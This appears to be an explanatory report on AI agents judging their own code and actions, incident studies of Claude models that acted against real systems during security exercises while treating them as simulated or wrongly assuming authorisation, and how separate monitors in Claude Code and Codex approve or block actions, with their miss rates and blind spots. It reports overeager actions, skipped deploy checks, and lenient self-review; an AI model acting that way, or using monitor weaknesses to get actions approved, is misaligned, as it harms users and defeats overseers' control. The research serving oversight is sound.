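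In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after it had leaked them itself. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier abstract on the same bias, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports a smaller average change for a simpler action. Models that the researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

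The results conflict on whether self-review is worse in the same turn or the next. The AUROC figures and the paper's conclusion suggest it is worse in the same turn, but approval of insecure patches rose most in the next turn. It is therefore unclear whether a harness benefits from waiting for the next message before asking the agent to check its work.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a user's message and varied only whether the stated author was the model itself, another model or nobody. Each model's average ratings were usually within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Ratings changed greatly only when the patch was in the model's own reply. An instruction to treat the code as a stranger's may therefore do little if the code stays in that reply, though the researchers tested such wording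 only in the fresh context.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before it rated the risk of its own code didn't consistently strengthen or weaken the bias. In some cases the bias weakened, and the researchers suggest this happened because the harness removes the reasoning from the record afterwards, which leaves a conversation that looks less like one the model would have produced.

### Why tests on other models' code hide the bias

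Developers usually test how well a model reviews code on a fixed set of patches with known faults, most of them written by other models or human programmers. The bias often disappears on these patches, even when they are inserted into the conversation as though the model had written them. In the correctness test, AUROC for another model's patches was 0.99 in both the same turn and the next turn, as good as in a fresh context. A developer would conclude from this result that self-assessment works, but in use the agent would be judging its own code, for which AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92.

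A developer can choose the wrong threshold in the same way. Suppose the developer blocks any patch rated below 5 because faulty patches in the fixed set average 3. If the model rates its own faulty patches two points higher, many of them will pass, and the developer could not have predicted this from the original test.

If the plot's caption is right, it compares GPT-5's own ratings with Claude Sonnet 4's, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two models and not only whether the judge wrote the code. A larger comparison, in which each model rated patches by every other model, gives better evidence. The shift in ratings was greatest when a model rated its own patches and was small or absent for most other pairs. In a fresh context, however, models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'.

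These comparisons imply that something about a model's own text affects its judgment when that text appears in its own reply. The misunderstanding that led to the faulty patch can't explain why the model approves it, because the same misunderstanding would affect its rating in a fresh context, where it did well. The wording of the request can't be the whole cause either, because the same wording has much less effect when the patch is another model's.

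Models can sometimes detect text that someone else has inserted into their replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against the models' usual preferences, even on harmless questions such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. When asked whether any text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35% of these cases, depending on where the text was. It never flagged an unaltered reply.

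A model's claim about whether it wrote a text is a poor guide to how authorship affects it. Across the models Wang and colleagues tested, noticing inserted text barely correlated with returning to the usual preference. When the researchers showed models records of coding sessions, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the successful ones as their own, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of them, including most of its own successes. Some answers depended on formatting tags that the test software had accidentally left in the text. The results make it plausible that a model responds to its own text, but the researchers didn't ask for ratings of code, so the results don't explain why a model would become more lenient.

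Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. The experiments are also short, whereas a working agent may take hundreds of steps, and the harness may replace the early part of a long session with a summary. The study doesn't show whether the bias grows or fades over such a session. Only the correctness task had test results to check the ratings against. On the other tasks, the researchers could show that ratings moved, but the standard they compared them with was the fresh-context rating or their own labels. The 200 scenarios used actions that the rating model hadn't chosen, which may have made the bias look weaker there.

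### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Researchers had already found that models favour their own work when choosing between several candidates, a tendency called self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng demonstrated it for text summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Models could to some extent recognise their own summaries, and they also preferred them. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better or worse, the preference strengthened or weakened accordingly, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

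Self-preference could affect an agent choosing between its own patch and a colleague's. It is harder to interpret than self-attribution bias because the patches being compared differ. A strong model may prefer its own patch because that patch is better, and a judge that has misunderstood the problem may favour a wrong answer whoever wrote it. An agent deciding whether to run a single script isn't choosing between candidates, but it can still judge the script too leniently.

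The self-correction blind spot concerns errors that a model would correct in someone else's text but leaves in its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply and let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that the model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

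A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error and 28% after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. Two commercial models had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These errors were planted, and they were in arithmetic, mathematical reasoning and simple factual answers, not code. Tsui separately took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise many of the rest, whoever had made them. The 64.5% therefore can't be taken as the share of an agent's bugs that it could fix if they came from someone else.

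Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training data. The example answers used to train ordinary chat models rarely show an error being corrected, while examples from reasoning models contain many corrections. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76%.

The blind spot looks like a different failure from self-attribution bias, although both depend on whose turn the text is in. The blind spot appears with planted errors that the model never made, whereas planting another model's patch usually removes self-attribution bias. A prompt to reconsider nearly eliminates the blind spot, but extra reasoning had no consistent effect on the ratings. Tsui measured whether a model changes course without being asked, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict. An agent could fail in both ways, first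 by continuing past a bad line and then by rating it too highly when the harness asks for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes moving the review to a new session partly because of the blind spot, but it doesn't measure whether the blind spot disappears there.

### When the agent misreads its surroundings

An agent's judgement of its own code also depends on where it thinks the code will run. A command that is harmless in a simulation may do serious damage on a real system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines how several Claude models got this wrong. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access. A setup error gave them access, and they acted against real outside systems.

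In one session, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence against this, Anthropic showed the outputs of its commands one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original session, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

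The contrast between 79% and 1% overstates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question about each output, while the working model was busy with its task and didn't have to comment. The copies also hadn't read the instructions that said there was no internet, which would give a model that trusted them some reason to interpret doubtful evidence differently.

A second case avoids one of these problems. An internal research model spent part of its session investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. It classed 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while separate copies of the model classed 66% of the same observations that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the session, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake wasn't a fluke.

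The timing suggests that commitment to a plan played a part. Anthropic paused copies of the Mythos 5 session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and later to almost nothing, even as evidence grew that the systems were real. It jumped back to about 40% after the harness summarized the session for the second time. The first summary had no such effect, so summarizing the session doesn't reliably fix the problem.

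Even a better judgement didn't always change what the model did. In one set of replays, just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

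A reminder of the task's limits worked best when it was the last thing the model had read. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. The experiment can't distinguish the influence of the model's own actions from the usual weakening of an instruction as more text follows it. In either case, a warning at the start of a session may have little influence by the time a coding agent runs the code.

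Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the name matched and the site was reachable. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not extend that far. In replays of the key moments, the model raised ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

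These sessions were security exercises, not ordinary use. They were much longer than the tests by Khullar and colleagues and involved real outside systems, but they don't cleanly measure self-attribution bias. The models had been given misleading instructions, had already worked for hours, and could no longer finish the exercise as intended. Each of these could have distorted their judgement, whoever had written the earlier steps.

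They also show that a model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because they had stated that belief in their reasoning. It now considers that claim too strong. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity found weak signs of doubts it hadn't expressed, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

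Newer models did better in simulated tests designed to provoke biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Both newer models also acknowledged the bias almost every time when asked about the sessions from the incidents. But those sessions recorded other models' actions, and Anthropic cautions that a model may answer differently about its own.

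## How a separate monitor approves or blocks an action

A harness can have a monitor, rather than the agent, decide whether a command runs. The monitor may use the same model as the agent, but it judges the command in a separate call, so the command is not part of its own earlier reply. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias when it was. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate the two. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, so the agent may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The monitor only has to decide whether one action should run.

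Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the design and error rates of the monitors in their coding agents. Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview for a single plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses another mode. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which Codex users can choose instead of approving actions themselves.

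### One command through auto mode

One case in Anthropic's incident log involves a deploy command, which puts a new version of some software into service. The command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic says auto mode would block the second attempt because it could affect systems that other people share. The command would go through these steps:

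1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. If a rule allowed this exact command, it would run without reaching the monitor.
2. Claude Code checks whether the action is exempt. Reading files is generally exempt, and so is editing most files in the project folder, because the user can review those edits later through version control. A deploy command isn't exempt, so it goes to the monitor.
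3. The monitor makes a quick decision by producing a single token that means either block or allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. Most commands pass at this stage and run.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the monitor reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It looks for a block rule that fits the command, then for an exception to the rule, and then for evidence that the user authorised the action. A request to deploy the software would not authorise skipping the check.
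5. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent in place of the command's output, and tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent might then fix whatever made the check fail, or ask the user.

Splitting the decision into two stages saves money and time. The first stage generates only one token, and the second can reuse most of the first stage's processing because only the last instruction differs.

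Returning the denial to the agent makes false alarms tolerable, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt. If each false alarm ended the session, a long task would seldom finish. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Claude Code originally ended unattended sessions at that point because there was nobody to ask, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action.

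Rules the user writes can let many commands run without the monitor's review. In June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program run through Python or Node, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on but keeps narrow ones. A rule for "npm test", the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests, therefore lets the tests run without review. In Zhu and colleagues' poisoned repositories, planted code succeeded most often when the task was to run the tests.

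Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's session where a user's message would normally appear, so a monitor that checked only that session might treat the whole task as authorised. The monitor therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, reviews each action while it works, and examines the full record when it finishes. If the final check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning at the top.

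### What the monitor receives

Auto mode's monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code leaves out all of the agent's prose, all tool output, and read-only calls such as file searches.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what the monitor reads so that the agent can't argue for its own action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was certainly its own, and the monitor could believe it. Without the prose, the monitor has to judge the action from the command and the user's words.

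Hostile text usually enters a session through tool outputs, so hiding them from the monitor protects it from most prompt injections. The agent still reads tool outputs, but a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. To succeed, an injection has to get past that scan and make the agent issue a command that the monitor approves.

This protection also removes useful evidence, a drawback Anthropic accepts. If an agent tries to cancel a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

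Anthropic tested two alternatives on its collection of overeager actions. The monitor performed worse when given the agent's prose and the tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's account to influence the verdict. When given only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic publishes no numbers for either alternative.

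Since March, Anthropic has given the monitor some facts it previously lacked. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether the repository contains any and reports the result to the monitor. It also reports whether the destination of a push is public or private. These facts come from Claude Code's own checks, so they add evidence without exposing the monitor to the agent's arguments or the full text of files and web pages.

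The monitor can still lack the most important evidence, because when the agent runs a program it didn't write, the monitor may see only the program's name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked the agent to run a compiled deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. Auto mode, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, allowed the command. The command was exactly what the user had requested, and nothing in its text revealed the overwriting.

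### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

Codex relies first on a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit the project and run local commands without review. When the agent needs to do something the sandbox blocks, such as reaching a website or changing a file elsewhere on the machine, it asks for permission, and Auto-review approves or denies the request in place of the user. Auto-review also handles some approvals for connected apps and for visits to new websites.

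| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that no rule or exemption covers, including most shell commands | Those that would otherwise pause for the user's approval, mainly at the sandbox boundary |
| Agent's prose | Removed | Included, except for hidden reasoning |
| Tool outputs | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Further evidence | Selected facts supplied by Claude Code | Read-only checks by the monitor itself, which are rare |
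| Repeated denials | Claude Code returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so Auto-review reduced interruptions by a factor of 240.

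That convenience depends on the sandbox preventing serious harm. A command that deletes the user's work inside the project folder may never reach the monitor, because the sandbox permits changes there. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison of approval systems because most of the harmful actions they tested would not have reached it under Codex's default settings.

OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about showing tool outputs to the monitor. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, its monitor normally receives relevant outputs and the updates that the agent showed the user. It could therefore see that a job number came from a list the agent had just read. But it may also read hostile text, which it then has to recognise as untrusted. Anthropic's experiment supports removing the outputs, but it used Anthropic's own monitor, and the result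 may not apply to a monitor that can look things up.

Codex also handles user approval differently. After a denial, the user can select the exact action and approve it for one retry. The retry goes back through Auto-review with a note of the user's approval, and the monitor can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

Both monitors have changed since their first published tests. Auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. Users can choose another model, and for many sessions Anthropic's servers run the review as part of the main model's requests.

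OpenAI's documentation still doesn't name the model behind Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues said in April that it was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning, but two weeks earlier a change to the Codex software had already replaced the name GPT-5.4 with "codex-auto-review". Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, interprets this change as a move to a purpose-built model, but a new label alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained a new model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the beginning of August, so the April error rates may not describe the current monitor.

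### Anthropic's first error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the monitor's two stages together missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial leaks. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and many of the artificial leaks were obfuscated. Anthropic also measured the first stage alone, and counted false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents.

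| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. On the 10,000 real calls, it cut false alarms from about 850 to 40. On the 1,000 artificial leaks, it raised misses from 18 to 57. Anthropic chose a monitor that people would leave switched on over one that caught as much as possible. A monitor that wrongly blocked one call in 12 might well lead users to go back to running everything without approval.

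The monitor missed 9 of the 52 overeager actions, or 17%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. If the true rate were 9%, the monitor would miss about 5 of 52 on average, and 9 misses would be near the upper end of what chance would normally produce. If it were 30%, the monitor would miss about 16 on average, and 9 would be near the lower end. The interval for the artificial leaks is much narrower, from about 4% to 7%.

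The range accounts only for chance, not for bias in how the 52 actions were collected. They came from Anthropic's staff, and each was included because somebody had noticed it. Overeager actions that nobody noticed may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

At the published rates, if 10 of 10,000 calls were overeager, the monitor would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless calls, so only about one block in six would be correct. Each incorrect block would lead to a single retry, which is a minor disruption.

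### Misreading the user's consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) as consent to a force-push, a related action that the user hadn't mentioned. In other misses, it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for similar actions later.

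Making the monitor better at reading code would not necessarily fix this, because it had already interpreted the command correctly. Anthropic tried changing the monitor's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. If the monitor requires explicit permission for every detail, it will block work the user obviously wanted.

Under the current rules, permission counts only if the user identifies both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch. An approval normally covers one action. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent can't lift that condition by deciding that the review has happened.

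These conditions exist only as text in the conversation. In a long session, Claude Code may replace older messages with a summary, and the monitor can lose a restriction if the summary omits it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends writing a rule that forbids the action.

The user's words can strongly influence the monitor's decision. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction was in the user's message. Deferring to the user is often correct, but a monitor that is mistaken about what the user said can make the wrong decision about a command it would otherwise have judged correctly. According to Anthropic, the monitor should refuse some actions whatever the user says, including sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants such an action has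 to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### OpenAI's results on synthetic cases

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections. The overeager actions included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

The 99.3% recall covers only injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the monitor mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, a judgement the researchers often shared. That may be reasonable, but the lower figure therefore partly measures disagreement about what should count as harmful.

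OpenAI also tested Auto-review on the hard section of MonitoringBench, a set of test sessions for monitors. Auto-review caught 96.1% of the sessions, meaning it would have rejected at least one action in each. A session can count as caught even if the monitor let several harmful steps through first, so the result isn't comparable with a rate for individual actions.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that employees had approved themselves. If the employees were always right, its false alarm rate on reviewed actions was 0.9%. But some of the denials may have been correct, because people sometimes approve dangerous requests. OpenAI's 0.9% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because OpenAI counted only actions that crossed the sandbox boundary.

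OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. Anthropic's monitor did much better on artificial leaks than on real overeager actions. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it used, so readers can't calculate a range for its rates. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review can be misled into approving commands and does not guarantee security.

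### A test with deliberately ambiguous requests

An independent test in April 2026 produced a much higher miss rate for auto mode. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for DevOps work (deploying software and managing the systems it runs on). Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent's responses contained 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared how auto mode handled each one with a prepared answer.

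Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One cause was that 36.8% of all actions never reached the monitor, because they were edits to files in the project folder. Of the 160 actions the monitor reviewed, it approved 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Those percentages imply roughly the following counts:

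| | Should have been stopped | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked it | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Monitor allowed it | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Monitor never received it | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

On these counts, a perfect monitor would still have missed 51 of the 142 dangerous actions, or 36%. Auto mode's miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, when the task was to clean up leftover files and records. Agents often lacked the command-line tool they expected, so they edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. These edits had a similar effect to using the tool, but auto mode treats file edits as routine.

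The monitor blocked about 30% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which actions were dangerous. Stricter instructions would have caught more dangerous actions but probably blocked more harmless ones.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that made it hard to tell what the user had authorised, and Anthropic had already found that most of its monitor's mistakes involved this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and at least some must have been clear enough for an employee to refuse the action immediately. Ji and colleagues also counted harmful file edits that skipped the monitor, whereas Anthropic's rates cover only actions its monitor judged. Including those edits raises Ji and colleagues' rate from 70.3% to 81.0%, but even 70.3% is about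 four times Anthropic's rate.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an action went too far when the request is ambiguous, but each label allows only one answer. In practice, the user could clarify the request after a block. Neither rate measures the share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses in everyday use, because one collection contains actions that somebody noticed and the other contains requests written to be difficult.

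Anthropic has since changed the model and given the monitor more information, so the figures for reviewed actions may have improved. According to Claude Code's current documentation, edits in the project folder are still exempt from review, except in protected locations.

### Comparison with human approval

A monitor that misses many dangerous actions may still be safer than the person it replaces. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

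The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

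The testers became less careful as they saw more prompts, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers seem more likely to have approved commands out of habit than because they couldn't recognize the danger, since the commands were clearly dangerous. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of its plans, although they may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

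The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers had no project or data of their own to lose. It also used clearly dangerous commands, which don't test the judgement that auto mode finds hardest: whether the user agreed to a particular risk. A real user has an advantage in judging this, because they know what they meant by the request. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for either side of the comparison.

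Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to have their data analysed. For sessions that its safety system had already flagged, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

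Some of the difference could come from the two groups doing different work. Anthropic advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems, and users who follow that advice will do more of their riskiest work with manual approval. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety system had flagged, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

Anthropic, which sells the product, ran or commissioned all these comparisons. Even so, a gap as large as 13.6% to 89% is unlikely to disappear in a fairer test. Willison, commenting on a separate prompt injection test in the same announcement, asked for more independent confirmation. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode would make someone who had turned approval off much safer, but would arguably make someone who examined every action somewhat less safe.

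### Hardening the monitor after outside attacks

Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, to look for weaknesses in auto mode. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for a method of testing monitors from outside. The company inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. It also used existing benchmarks, including MonitoringBench, and ran more dynamic tests.

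The pilot lasted two weeks. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded and suggested improvements. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more facts about the repository, along with rules on which kinds of data could go where. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be slightly too low, because Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the monitor. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would have missed about 8% of them.

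The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fit the monitor to the examples. It also supports giving the monitor selected facts, since that was the main change. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not measure how often the monitor would miss attacks in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses and made them more malicious than what Claude would do unprompted. The announcement doesn't include a false alarm rate for the new version, so part of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions of every kind.

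## Whether a separate monitor does better than the acting agent

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well an acting agent and a separate monitor judge the same hostile repository code. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often their monitors miss harmful actions, and experiments with poisoned repositories measure how often agents run hostile code. Zhu and colleagues let every agent in their experiment run commands without approval and left other permission modes to future work, so their results don't provide this comparison. They recommend a light check for routine edits and a stricter review of test and configuration files before these run, but they didn't test this design, which was partly inspired by auto mode.

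### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether a separate monitor does better than the acting agent, researchers would need code whose effects they already know. In *Context Matters* (2026), a classifier built on GPT-5.3 marked 27% of the skills in one marketplace as suspicious, while a scanner from the networking company Cisco marked 14%. Those figures alone can't show whether the classifier caught more malware or raised more false alarms.

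Even with reliable labels, a fair comparison requires the monitor and the agent to have the same false alarm rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, found that models with higher miss rates often had lower false alarm rates. A monitor could therefore miss less than the agent just by blocking more of everything. The agent only goes ahead or stops, but if the monitor returns a score, researchers can adjust its threshold. They could measure how often the agent stops harmless work, set the monitor to the same rate, and compare the misses.

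The monitor and the agent should also judge the same code at the same point in the work. If the agent wrote the code, the test has to use what it wrote in that session, because most of its leniency towards its own work won't show up on samples from other models. The agent's verdict should count only if it comes in time to stop the code. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test set in shared workplaces, records a case in which Claude Opus 5 asked to run a compiled helper program and to inspect it in the same message, so its warning came after the program had run. In another case, GPT-6 Astra ran code after failing to read it. A monitor that rules on each command before it runs avoids late verdicts, but it can still misjudge the code.

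A test of whether the agent or the monitor has better judgement should give both the same information. In ordinary use, they often have different information. The agent may have read a file when the monitor has only its name, and the monitor's input may include the fact that a repository is public, which the agent hasn't checked. Researchers could run the test once with identical information to compare judgement, and again with whatever each normally receives to compare the products people use.

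In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) meet several of these conditions for skills. They gave agents 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one, chose the harmless tasks to resemble the malicious ones, and defined a successful attack in advance. They also ran the same models with a minimal set of tools and inside a full agent framework, to help separate the model's contribution from the framework's. A similar experiment on poisoned repositories, run with and without the monitor, would come much closer to settling the question.

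### Context, model, job and information

A monitor can differ from the acting agent by having a fresh context, using a different model, doing a narrower job or receiving different information. Commercial monitors usually combine several of these differences, so their error rates don't show which one helps.

The clearest evidence is that a fresh context helps. Khullar and colleagues found that a model judged its own patches more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where it had written them, so even a second copy of the same model can judge better than the acting agent. Asking the agent a follow-up question takes less compute, because the model can reuse its processing of the conversation so far, but Khullar and colleagues warn that this is probably less accurate.

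This result applies less directly to hostile code the agent finds than to code it writes. A poisoned test file enters the conversation as tool output, and the agent's own reply contains only the command that runs it. A fresh context may therefore help more with a script the agent wrote than with one from a repository or package.

The main reason to use a different model as the monitor is to get a stronger one. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risks and at working out what the user intended, though they publish no figures for this. But a monitor may run hundreds of times in a session, which pushes developers towards cheaper models. Claude Code's default monitor, Claude Sonnet 5, may therefore be weaker than the agent it checks. Letting the monitor reason before it answers can also matter. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a version of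 the small model Qwen3-4B that answers directly missed markedly more misbehaviour than a version that reasons in writing first.

A monitor's narrower job ought to help, because it has no task to finish. Bagmar and Saraf's experiment is consistent with this. The model recognised the malicious package once its only job was to review it, but the request for a review was also a hint that something might be wrong. None of the studies described here isolated the effect of the job, which would require giving two copies of a model the same record and the same warning, and asking only one of them to finish the task as well.

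Giving a monitor different information has the second-best experimental support, behind giving it a fresh context, although the main experiment concerns payments. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had four small open models check whether an agent's proposed payment was correct. Each model judged every payment three times, once from the invoice email, once from the company's record of the supplier and once from the supplier's website. This made twelve monitors, so the experiment could show whether monitors failed together because they used the same model or because they read the same source.

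Monitors tended to fail together when they read the same record, but using the same model made almost no difference. Zanolini measured how closely each pair's rate of joint failure tracked what the pair had in common, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.70 for reading the same record and 0.01 for using the same model. When a false record led one monitor to approve a fraud, it generally misled the other monitors that read it, but not the rest.

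Better models did not remove this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from three different companies, gave the same verdict in all 1,020 cases that Zanolini compared, and they were wrong exactly when the record they read was false. The choice of model did matter for the opposite mistake, blocking correct payments. Planted notes caused the small models to block many of these payments but had almost no effect on the strongest models.

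Zanolini then tested a rule that allows a payment only if monitors reading at least two different records approve it. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. The two rules let through equally few frauds.

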